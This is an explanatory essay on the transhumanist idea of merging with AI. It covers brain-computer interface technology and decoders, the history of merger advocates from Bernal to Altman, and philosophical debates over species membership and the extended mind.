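# Merging with AI: the transhumanist claim, and whether people could safely join with software they cannot inspect

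## What brain-computer interfaces and AI models are

Merging with AI is the idea that a person and an AI system could become one thinking being, through a lasting connection in which the system does part of the person's thinking. The idea belongs to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Its supporters imagine merging by implanting devices in the brain, replacing parts of the brain with artificial ones, or relying on AI so constantly that person and system become hard to tell apart. Brain implants are the most tangible of these routes, because some people already have them.

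A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity, stimulates the brain, or both, and exchanges signals with a computer. Current BCIs are mostly medical. They let people with paralysis use a computer or help them recover movement after a stroke.

### From a neuron to a cursor

When a neuron fires, the voltage across its membrane jumps for about a thousandth of a second, and a nearby electrode picks up a faint signal. When someone tries to move a hand, neurons in the hand area of the cortex change their firing rate, and different neurons respond to different directions of movement. A spinal injury cuts the path from these neurons to the muscles, but they still fire when the person tries to move, and a BCI for paralysis uses that activity.

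Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* describes how the N1, an implant made by the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, is put in place and used. Before surgery, a brain scan showed which areas became active when the first participant tried to move his hand and arm. A surgeon opened the skull over that spot, and a robot inserted 64 threads, each thinner than a hair, which together carry 1,024 electrodes. Electronics in the implant process the recordings and send them wirelessly to an application on an ordinary computer. The application contains the decoder, software that turns recorded brain signals into an estimate of what the user intends. The estimate moves a cursor, and the user sees where it went and adjusts his next attempt, as people do with a mouse.

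The simplest kind of decoder is a weighted sum. Count the pulses at each electrode during a short window, say a twentieth of a second, and call the counts r₁ to rₙ. The cursor's horizontal speed is then

v = b + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

and a second sum of the same form gives the vertical speed. To find the numbers w and b, engineers ask the user to attempt movements towards targets on a screen, so that they know what he intends, and compute the values that bring the formula closest to those intentions. Working decoders can be a good deal more elaborate, but they too take in numbers and put out an estimate.

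The algorithm that decodes brain signals is fitted to each user, because the electrodes sit beside different neurons in every brain. Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip* describes Neuralink's algorithm as tuned to the user's own neural patterns. The calibration also needs upkeep. The first British recipient of a Neuralink implant, a man with motor neurone disease, began moving a cursor the day after his operation in October 2025. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* reports that he was still working on his calibration daily after he went home.

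### Reading from the brain and writing to it

Everything in that chain runs from brain to machine. A device writes to the brain by stimulating it, passing small currents through electrodes to make neurons fire that would otherwise have stayed quiet. Deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease have worked this way for decades.

The best-known new implants record brain signals but do not stimulate the brain. These include Neuralink's N1 and the Connexus, made by the American company Paradromics. The Stentrode, from the New York company Synchron, also senses signals without stimulating, as Medical Tubing + Extrusion notes. A device from the German firm CorTec both records and stimulates. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes a stroke patient whose implant was used to support the recovery of his movement and also let him control a computer by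 thought. CorTec's chief executive said that, to the company's knowledge, this was the first documented case of one implant doing both jobs in one patient. The claim comes from the company and concerns one person, but it is not technically surprising.

Neuralink also intends to write to the brain. Its *Clinical Trials* page lists a visual prosthesis for people with severe vision impairment as an upcoming trial, and the milestone it gives so far is an implant in a blind cat. Stimulation can steady a tremor or produce spots of light, but no device now in human use can put a sentence or a chain of reasoning into someone's head. Stimulation also carries its own dangers, and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, treats it as an exposure additional to the implant itself.

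### Source code, model weights and guesses about intent

Source code is a program's instructions in the form in which people write and read them. One line might make the computer register a click whenever firing at certain electrodes passes a threshold, and an engineer who reads the line knows what the program will do. The source code of the neural networks behind current AI models is fairly short and mostly describes arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers, adds, applies a simple function, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers in these tables are the model weights, and a large model has billions of them. They are set during training, when an automatic procedure runs the network on a vast number of examples and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Someone with only the source code would know what arithmetic the model does but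 almost nothing about how it will behave, and opening the weights would show them a very long list of decimals.

Two kinds of decoder differ in the same way. The weighted sum above also uses numbers fitted to data, but it has only one per electrode for each direction, and anybody can look up how much electrode 212 contributes to a leftward movement. Once fitted, it applies the same rule to every signal, and it contains no information about what people usually want to do or say. A decoder built around a large AI model has that information and uses it to fill in what the signal leaves unclear.

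One reason to want a brain-computer interface is to regain speech. The first long-term user of the Connexus is a 68-year-old woman in Michigan whose motor neuron disease has made her speech very hard to understand. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes how it works. When she tries to say a word, more than 400 electrodes record activity in the brain area that normally controls the mouth and larynx. AI software identifies the likely phonemes (the single sounds, such as "p", that make up words) and assembles them into words and then sentences, which a computer reads aloud.

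Some of those sounds will be ambiguous. A standard way to choose between candidate sentences is Bayes' rule:

P(sentence | signal) ∝ P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor on the right measures how well the recorded activity fits a sentence. The second measures how probable the sentence is without the recording, which a language model trained on a great deal of human writing can estimate. Suppose a user tries to say "I feel bold", and the signal favours "bold" over "cold" by three to two, but the language model rates "I feel cold" nine times as probable as "I feel bold". Multiplying the odds gives eighteen to three for "cold", so the computer says "cold". This correction usually helps, because people usually say the likelier thing, and without it a noisy recording could yield gibberish. But more of the sentence comes from the model when the signal is weaker.

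Companies expect to rely on such models more. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took a stake in the BCI start-up Merge Labs in January 2026. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the company predicted that AI operating systems would help such interfaces because they could "interpret intent", adjust to each user and keep working when the signals are sparse and noisy. This is an investor's forecast about products that do not exist yet. Synchron is moving the same way with an existing implant, which it describes as "now powered by" Chiral AI, a proprietary system.

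### The devices in late 2026

Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that it had worked with more than 30 participants, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). A Reuters report reproduced by Human Progress put the number at 21 in January and 12 the previous September. Neuralink also announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given it permission to run a pivotal trial, the larger study that the agency requires before a company may sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement, may be eligible. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the implant is still investigational and does not restore movement or natural speech, and that even a successful trial would not automatically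 put it on the market.

Participants mostly use the implant for what other people do with a computer. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's own publications, mentions a medical student who uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, a woman paralysed for twenty years who makes digital art, and a man who has fed himself with a robotic arm. Some participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, with a letter assigned to each. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse effects related to the device. All of this is the company's account of its own product. It is probably right about what people can do on a screen, which is easy to film, but outsiders would need access to the records to check the safety claim.

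Synchron's implant, the Stentrode, does not require open brain surgery. It is a mesh tube, similar to the stents that hold arteries open, which doctors insert through the jugular vein and guide to a blood vessel over the motor area. Endovascular Today's *Synchron's Brain Computer Interface Evaluated in COMMAND Early Feasibility Study* reports that the six patients in the American study had no serious adverse events related to the brain or its blood vessels in twelve months. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which draws on reporting by *Wired*, says that ten people received the first version and that Synchron has paused trials of its wireless successor because the lead from the implant to the rest of the electronics did not perform as expected. The company says it made the decision itself and found no safety problem.

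Paradromics is at an earlier stage. Paradromics (2026) reports that it carried out its first long-term implantation in June 2026 and that the participant, the woman in Michigan, now uses the device to text and make phone calls. In October the FDA let the company recruit across the United States. Chinese groups, including the Shanghai company StairMed and the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, have also implanted BCIs in people.

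Some BCIs do not require surgery. The IpsiHand, which the FDA has cleared for sale, reads a stroke patient's brain activity through a headset and opens and closes a brace on the patient's hand when it detects an attempt to move. In a randomised trial with 62 people in the main analysis, 55.5% of users made a clinically meaningful gain in twelve weeks, compared with 9.6% of those who did ordinary home exercises, according to Kandu's *BCI Study Published in Stroke* (2026), a release from the manufacturer. The signal is blurred because sensors outside the skull pick up the combined activity of great numbers of neurons.

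Merge Labs, the OpenAI-backed start-up, hopes to escape that trade-off. Its co-founders include the BCI researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in a personal capacity. It raised about $250 million in its seed round, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). It plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information by means such as ultrasound, which reaches deep into the brain, without placing implants in brain tissue. OpenAI calls the firm a research lab and describes products as a later goal. Subsense, a smaller company with $27 million, wants people to inhale nanoparticles that a magnetic cap would then use to read and stimulate neurons. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026)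 reported that Subsense was still experimenting on mice in September 2026 and that the cap it showed was a non-functional mock-up.

There is little evidence about living with an implant for many years. Tu found that study groups are small and sometimes overlap, and that long-term monitoring is incomplete. The reported harms include wound complications and the loss of functions that participants had come to depend on. He advises against treating any type of implanted BCI as generally safe.

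### What Noland Arbaugh's implant does

Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down after an accident in 2016, received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. In *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE* magazine, Vance explains that the implant's electrodes sit in the motor cortex and read electrical signals there. He is therefore wrong to write, in the same article, that while other people talk to AI through chat windows, Arbaugh "would have it fused right into his brain".

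Arbaugh's implant records the brain activity that occurs when he tries to move a hand. Software on a separate computer turns the recordings into cursor movements and clicks. He sees the result on a screen, and the electrodes send nothing back to his brain. If he asks a chatbot a question, he enters text and reads the reply as anyone else does, but without using his hands. When he plays chess, he chooses the move, and the software only estimates where he wants the cursor.

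The change is still large for him. He previously used a tablet with a mouth-held stick, which a caregiver had to put in place and which he could use only while sitting up. Neuralink's second post titled *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that he used the implant for 69 hours in one week, about half of that time for his own purposes, and often while lying in bed.

Arbaugh's case comes closest to a merger in his dependence on the software. In the weeks after surgery, a number of the threads slipped out of his brain, 85% of them by his account in Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. His score for speed and accuracy with the cursor fell from about 8 bits per second to about 2. Neuralink's medical team preferred not to operate again, so its engineers rewrote how the system records and translates his signals, and the score returned to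 around 8. He regained control of the cursor because other people changed the program, not because his brain healed or anyone replaced the hardware.

Users report that the device stops feeling like a device. Tesla Mag relays Neuralink's description of how a participant begins by trying to move a hand and, within minutes, stops thinking about the hand and simply moves the cursor where he wants. Skilled typists experience a keyboard in much the same way. This is evidence of fluent control, but it does not show that the computer has taken over any of the thinking. Speech implants come closer to that because their software helps choose the words, but they still rely on brain activity from attempted or imagined speech, and the user supplies the thought. Shared thinking would need a device that reads far more than movement and speech, a way of writing detailed content back to the brain, and an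 AI system that does some of the reasoning in between. Neuralink says that its ultimate goal is an input and output platform for "every aspect of the human brain", but Arbaugh's implant provides only output, from the part that moves his hand.

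## The claim that humans and AI will become one species, and who has made it

People who say that humans will merge with AI may mean any of three things. Some predict that the merger will happen. Some think it would be good if it did. Others think merging is the best way for people to survive the arrival of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Each claim could be true without the others. A person might expect the merger and dread it, or find it distasteful and still recommend it for the sake of survival. Writers on the subject often switch between these claims without saying so, and progress with brain implants is evidence only for the prediction.

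### Bernal and Huxley

J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) contained much of the idea before the electronic computer existed. Bernal was an Irish crystallographer and committed Marxist whose colleagues, according to McCray's *Worldly Devils* (2015), included H. G. Wells and Julian and Aldous Huxley. He asked readers to take his account of the future body as a fable. People would spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body. Surgeons would then move the brain into a rigid cylinder, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and connect its nerves to telescopes, radio receivers and mechanical limbs.

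Bernal reasoned that if surgeons could connect a nerve to an electrical apparatus, they could also connect it, by wire or radio, to a brain cell in another person. Several people might stay linked until they worked as one organism with shared memories. New members would replace those who died, so the compound mind could go on indefinitely. He also thought that replacing a brain cell with a synthetic device would not interrupt consciousness. This is an early version of gradual replacement, in which the brain's parts are exchanged one by one for artificial ones that do the same work. Bernal's proposal does not involve AI, since artificial tissue might take over memory and reflexes but all the joined minds are human.

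Bernal gave his scheme "about an even chance" and expected it to produce "virtually a new species or several new species". Scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would transform themselves and leave the rest behind. Bernal thought such a split was hard because science needed recruits from the whole population and scientists felt the same loyalty to humanity as everyone else, but he expected both obstacles to weaken. The altered minority might then leave for space and keep the Earth as "a human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants would never notice. Or there might not be room for both groups, and the better organised would reduce the numbers of the others. He seems on the whole to have approved, since he called normal man "an evolutionary dead end", but in his last pages he left open whether people would turn away from such a future.

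Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, usually gets the credit for the word "transhumanism". His essay *Transhumanism* (1957) does not mention merging with machines. He defined the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and had in mind better education, a better social environment, limits on population growth and techniques for spiritual experience. He wanted the species to transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", not just Bernal's ten per cent. Huxley did expect human life to change enormously, and compared the step to the one that separates us from Peking man, an early human whose fossils come from China. But he held only that such a change would be good, and it is a stretch to cite him in favour of brain implants. According to *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, the modern sense of the word dates from Max More and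 his colleagues at the Extropy Institute.

### Licklider's partners and Moravec's successors

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a much more practical union. He had kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85% of what he regarded as thinking time went on finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and similar chores. He argued that computers could do this work while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. People who now ask a chatbot to search the literature and plot the findings work roughly as he described.

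Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means a close union between two dissimilar organisms. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. He hoped that faster machines, better programming languages and better displays would couple brains and computers very tightly, without surgery. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he expected the partnership to end and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He thought the period before then, which might last ten years or five hundred, would be the most creative in human history. He welcomed the partnership but did not present it as a way to survive.

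Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years (*Mind Children*, 1988). His argument starts from the fact that humans inherit genes from their parents and culture from brains, libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture can pass from one machine to the next without people. Moravec foresaw a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny".

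The date came from a calculation that he set out in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989). The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce the equivalent of each one. That makes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got ten trillion. The price of computing had been falling by a factor of 1,000 every twenty years. At that rate, the time needed to improve by a factor f is

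years = 20 × log₁₀(f) / 3

Moravec calculated that a desk computer of the late 1980s was about a million times too slow to match the human brain, and that computers would close the gap in forty years, by roughly 2029. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the rest of the brain does the same kind of work as the retina, and it covers only hardware. For the software, Moravec relied on roboticists to retrace the evolution of animal minds one ability at a time.

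Moravec proposed merging for people who don't want to be left out. He complained that a long life would lose much of its point if we had to spend it listening to superior machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. *Superhumanism*, Platt's magazine profile from the 1990s, describes two of the procedures Moravec suggested. In one, a robot surgeon removes a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, while a computer takes over the work of each layer. In the other, surgeons cut the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of a volunteer's brain and put a computer in the gap. The computer monitors the signals between the halves until it has learned their code, then adds its own input, such as help with mathematics, new ideas or friendly advice. The second procedure would be a full merger, because the computer would do some of the thinking.

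Platt reports that Moravec expected robots to match humans by 2040 and eventually to make us extinct "in our present form", and that he thought this was the best thing we could hope for. Moravec did not offer merging as a way to save the human species, since he expected machines to displace it in any case. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called Moravec's *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose used the word "horrific" twice in his review. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, discussed similar ideas in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), including artificial "mind children" that would think a million times faster than people.

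### Warwick, Kurzweil and Musk

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, experimented on himself. He wrote in *Cyborg 1.0* (Warwick, 2000) that he was born human by "an accident of fate" and that people could change this. In August 1998 he had a chip put into his arm. For nine days it let a computer track him around his department, open his laboratory door and switch on the lights. In 2002 he had electrodes implanted in the nerves of his left forearm. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* describes how he closed his hand in New York and a robotic hand in Reading copied the movement. His wife agreed to a similar implant, and his nervous system received a pulse whenever she moved her hand.

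Warwick's first chip did little more than a staff pass, and the forearm electrodes carried simple signals to and from an arm. Neither implant came with software that did any of his thinking. He wanted to go further because he thought people had to merge with machines to survive and keep their place in society, though he expected many not to. He expected superintelligent machines to occupy the top of society, and told Scientific American that people who refuse implants would become "some sort of subspecies", as cows are now. Times Higher Education's *The latest in silicon implants* quotes his earlier warning that the human race would become as outmoded as the dinosaurs.

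The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has done the most to attach dates to the idea. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contain dozens of predictions, including these:

| Book | Date | What Kurzweil expected by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2019 | Life expectancy above 100 |
| 1999 | 2029 | Machines routinely pass the Turing test, which asks whether people can tell a machine from a person in conversation; computers communicate through direct neural pathways |
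| 1999 | 2099 | Humans and computers have merged, and people live indefinitely |
| 2005 | About 2020 | $1,000 buys as much computing power as one human brain |
| 2005 | 2040 | Technology exists for uploading, which means running a copy or continuation of a person's mind on a computer |
| 2005 | 2045 | The singularity, "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", in which human and machine intelligence merge |

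The forecast about conversation has proved much more accurate than the one about lifespans, since life expectancy remains well below 100 in every country. Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each stage of technology helps to build the next, so progress is exponential. He expects people to merge with AI gradually, as implants take over a growing share of their thinking. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil confuses data about the brain with insight into it. Linden argued that the data may grow exponentially, but understanding grows much more slowly. This objection matters more for a merger than for a chatbot, because engineers can train a language model without knowing how brains work, but they can't add a useful thought to a brain without knowing quite a lot about how it represents thoughts.

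Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in June 2024, and in September 2026 he became product and vision adviser to Subsense, which hopes to reach the brain with inhaled nanoparticles. Oreskovic reports that at the event announcing his appointment, Kurzweil said "Ultimately we want to merge" the smartphone with the brain, and that external devices are a barrier that slows people's access to AI. Kurzweil clearly believes the merger is coming and will be good, and he argues more from the growth of human abilities than from fear of AI. Subsense is unlikely to help him meet his 2029 date for neural communication, since Oreskovic judges its technology to be years from availability, if it ever leaves the laboratory.

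The public associates "symbiosis" between people and AI with Elon Musk more than with anyone else. Vance, who has reported on Neuralink since 2018, says Musk thinks humans and machines will become one. This is a journalist's summary, and it attributes only the prediction to Musk. Neuralink's stated goal of an input and output platform for the whole brain suggests that he also wants the merger to happen. But a company can pursue that goal for medical reasons, and Neuralink's work so far doesn't show what Musk thinks people need to live alongside superintelligence.

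### What Altman wrote in "The Merge"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his short 2017 essay *The Merge* that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merger between 2025 and 2075, but he thought it had already started. As evidence, he said that phones tell us what to do and when, social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines decide what we think. He added that people improve AI as it changes them, and that this process "probably cannot be stopped".

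Much of Altman's essay describes harm in the early stages of the merge. He said that he had become "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to fight it, that he was angry and unhappy more often, and that he could remember having an attention span. He expected attention hacking to be this generation's equivalent of the sugar epidemic.

Altman's passage about algorithms makes two claims. The first is that the systems behind phones and feeds "are no longer understood by any one person". That would also be true of an airliner, but its makers can explain it between them because somebody understands each part. The second is that the systems pursue the goals their creators set "in ways that no human could figure out". This claim is much stronger, since it means that even the whole company could not explain how the system gets its results. Altman raised this as a reason to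 take the merge seriously. He did not ask whether it was also a reason to avoid joining with such a system.

His case for merging is about survival. If two species want the same thing and only one can have it, he wrote, they will come into conflict, and in this case both would want to be the dominant species. He therefore called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and hoped for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". The alternative was that humans would serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main system.)

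Altman used "merge" in more than one sense. The merge he said had already begun is the influence of phones and feeds on their users, but the one he thought might save us is a community in which everyone cares about everyone else. More of that influence would not produce such a community, because by his own account feeds optimize for whatever their creators choose. He also allowed that a merge might mean electrodes in the brain or becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", which would have very different effects on a conflict between species. He gave good examples of dependence on software, but they are weak evidence that the merger he recommended is coming.

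On 1 May 2026 Altman posted that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes the post as an attempt to calm people worried about AI layoffs and contrasts it with Altman's 2017 essay. The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, since merging would be a form of augmentation and Altman recommended it in 2017 because he did not want AI to replace people. But the essay describes AI as a rival species with ambitions of its own, while the post describes it as a tool. The essay's main reason for merging is to prevent a war with that species, and this reason disappears if OpenAI is building only tools. If the essay is right about AI, however, OpenAI's decision to build tools doesn't guarantee that it will end up with tools.

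Altman still holds the larger hope. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes him telling *The New Yorker* in 2026 that winning would mean that "people crazy uplevel" and that an "insane sci-fi future" comes true for everyone.

### Could people and AI be one species?

Humans and AI will almost certainly not become one species in the biological sense. Under the best-known definition, which the biologist Ernst Mayr popularised in the 1940s, a species is a group of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. An AI model has no genes and cannot have children with anyone, so it cannot belong to *Homo sapiens*. A person with a brain implant is still a member of the species, and their children are born without the implant.

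Mutual dependence does not make two species one. Licklider's fig tree and the insect that pollinates it would die out without each other, yet they remain separate species. Separate organisms have occasionally merged in the strict sense. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, and they are now part of us because mothers pass them on in the egg. An AI system would have to become part of human reproduction in some comparable way. Implants that a surgeon has to fit in every generation would not meet that condition, and neither would uploading, which does away with the body.

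Interbreeding is a poor test of species for organisms that reproduce without sex, such as bacteria, so biologists rely more on common descent to classify them. Moravec's word "progeny" appeals to a kind of descent, since people build the machines and pass their culture on to them. But a legal code also inherits its contents from earlier generations, and no one classifies it as a relative. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children*, Leithauser points out that Moravec's forecast would add a division to the tree of life deeper than the one between plants and animals, between an empire of organic life and an empire of inorganic life. That would make two groups rather than one species, and Bernal's human zoo and Warwick's subspecies would also divide humans.

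Altman's "one team" suggests a looser meaning, in which a species is a community with shared interests. People and AI systems could perhaps form such a community, but calling it a species is misleading. Humans have fought each other throughout their history despite being one species, while a blind person and a guide dog work together well. Groups fight when they want something they can't both have, even if they belong to the same species. The looser claim is therefore about whether AI systems would care about people, and an electrode in a person's brain would not by itself make them care.

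### Torres's objection and the transhumanist reply

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, argues that the merger would mean the end of humanity. Torres thinks Altman's idea leads to uploading. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that uploading our brains into the cloud was "the full-on-crazy version" of the merge and that he would love it. He later signed up with Nectome, a company that offered to preserve customers' brains for uploading. Uploaded minds would have no bodies and not age. They could copy memories and personality traits to one another until the boundaries between individuals became porous. Torres concludes that they would differ so much from us that we would classify them as a new species, "digital posthumans".

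The rest of the argument, published in Truthdig, is that if everyone became digital, *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, so a plan to avoid extinction by merging would cause it. The essay calls support for such a plan "pro-extinctionist" and counts Altman among the supporters. Both articles add that most people would never get the choice, because the billionaires who own the computers would keep the digital world for themselves.

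The objection is strong against universal uploading but weak against most other things people call merging. Someone with an implant or a chatbot friend is still a member of *Homo sapiens* and can have human children. Truthdig connects Altman's essay to uploading by arguing that a superintelligence cannot become biological, so humans would have to become digital to join its species. But Altman asked for a team, whose members needn't be made of the same material. Saying that he wants humanity to disappear is also unfair, since he presented fading away as the outcome to avoid. That description better fits Moravec, who wrote of a human race swept away by its artificial progeny and considered this good news.

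Transhumanists reply that our descendants can differ greatly from us and still be a continuation of humanity. Bernal anticipated the objection in 1929, admitting that his mechanised man would look "strange, monstrous and inhuman" to anyone new to the idea, but insisting that such a man was only the logical outcome of present humanity. Kurzweil likewise maintains that the intelligence that emerges from the singularity will still represent human civilisation. The argument has some merit, since our own ancestors included early humans very different from us, and few people consider their gradual change into *Homo sapiens* a catastrophe. If the only loss is a biological category, and every person who wanted to live on still does, it is not obvious that anyone has been harmed.

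How far the reply succeeds depends on what one wants to preserve. If it is human culture, machines that keep our science and music might be enough, even if every person had died. If it is the people now alive, the reply works only if a person survives being uploaded. That is a question about personal identity, and calling uploads our descendants does not settle it. If it is humanity as a biological species, Torres is right that uploading everyone would end it, even if the uploads were happy.

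The comparison with evolution also leaves out the people who would refuse to merge with AI. Early humans did not have to compete with a group that had chosen to upgrade itself and owned the infrastructure everyone else depended on. Bernal thought the transformation could look like a new species leaving humanity behind, or like a change in all of "the humanity that counts", with only "those too stupid or too stubborn to change" left over. The second description makes the merger sound like continuity only because it excludes the people who decline from the humanity that counts.

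## When a machine counts as part of a mind

A single person could merge with a machine even if humanity never became one species with AI. Merging must involve more than using a machine, since people who use pocket calculators have not merged with them. People describe many arrangements as merging, from looking something up to living without a brain, and these can be roughly ordered by how hard each would be to undo.

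### Six degrees of connection

| Degree | What the machine does | Can the person stop using it? | What the person loses if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional tool | Answers a question or does a sum on request | Yes, at any time | Some time |
| Constant assistant | Remembers, searches, drafts and recommends throughout the day, often unprompted | Yes, but unaided skills may have faded | Stored information and help with most daily tasks |
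| Implant that reads | Turns brain signals into cursor movements or words | Yes, by switching it off; removal takes surgery | The control or speech it restored |
| Implant that also writes | Also stimulates neurons, which changes what the person senses or does or, in some future device, thinks | Yes, if the person controls the switch and the brain has not come to rely on the device | The ability it supplied; faulty stimulation could also do harm |
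| Gradual replacement | Artificial parts take over the work of brain tissue, piece by piece | No, once the tissue has gone | Whatever the failed parts did, and eventually everything |
| Uploading | A computer runs the whole mind | No, unless a living brain remains to go back to | The whole mind, unless someone kept a copy |

Gradual replacement and uploading exist only as proposals, and they raise the further question of whether the same person would still be there afterwards.

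A machine inside the body does not necessarily do more of its user's thinking than one outside it. An implant that moves a cursor does almost none, while a chatbot on a laptop may plan its user's week, draft her letters and pick the articles she reads. A chatbot in constant use can therefore come closer to a merger than the implant, even though only the implant requires surgery.

Stopping can also be harder than it looks. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) cites research on habitual users of satellite navigation, who became disoriented when the app was unavailable and were worse at finding their own way. They could delete the app at any time, but deleting it would not restore the skill.

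### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that a mind can include things outside the body comes from *The extended mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. It starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. One player turns the shapes in his head, another presses a button to turn them on the screen, and a third, in the future, has a neural implant that turns them as fast as the computer does. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, and real players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if the implant's rotation counts as thinking, the button's should too, because the only difference is whether it happens inside or outside the skull.

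They generalise this into what philosophers now call the parity principle. When something in the world does a job that we would readily call thinking if it were done in the head, it is part of the thinking.

Clark and Chalmers's main example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

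Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read the entry. They answer that nobody describes Inga as first believing that the address is in her memory. Otto uses the notebook as automatically as she uses her memory, so adding a belief about where the address is stored explains nothing in either case.

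The thesis is narrower than its reputation. Clark and Chalmers allow that conscious experience may happen entirely in the head, and they do not count every handy source of information as part of a mind. They pick out four features of Otto's case:

- **Constancy:** he rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- **Direct access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
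- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he reads there without further thought.
- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and that is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers regard the first three criteria as crucial and past endorsement as arguable, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them, for instance through subliminal perception. Clark lists only the first three in *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis. By his reckoning, Otto's notebook and the Tetris implant meet them, but a book in his home library does not.

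### The objection from Adams and Aizawa

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to conclude that an object is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. They open their case with a joke that a pencil thought two plus two makes four because it was coupled to the mathematician. They also point out that nerves interact closely with muscles and make them contract, but are not part of the muscles.

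Adams and Aizawa think a process is cognitive because of its own nature, whatever it is connected to. They propose that thinking must involve "non-derived" content, which does not depend on convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means 53rd Street only because English speakers agreed on what such marks stand for, while what Inga's neurons stand for does not depend on any agreement. They add that brains process information on different principles from notebooks and gadgets, so no single science is likely to cover both. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* they call their position "contingent intracranialism", the view that human thinking happens, as a matter of fact, inside the skull. They do not rule out the possibility of a mind that extends beyond the brain.

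Clark replies that some thinking already uses conventional symbols. When someone solves a problem by picturing two overlapping circles, the overlap stands for shared members only by convention, yet the picturing is part of the thinking. He also imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed words and read them back later. He says we would count that store as part of the Martian mind, so Otto's words cannot be excluded just for being conventional. As for the science, he suspects that processes within the brain differ from one another about as much as they differ from processes that run through a notebook. *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, his direct answer to Adams and Aizawa, attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding.

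Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling alone proves nothing, but Clark and Chalmers base their argument on what the notebook does. It does the job of Otto's memory, or enough of it to explain where he walks, whereas a nerve does not do the job of the muscle it is coupled to. Whether that makes the entry a belief is partly a choice about how to use the word. Clark and Chalmers come close to admitting this when they say that "belief" ought to cover Otto because the wider use explains more.

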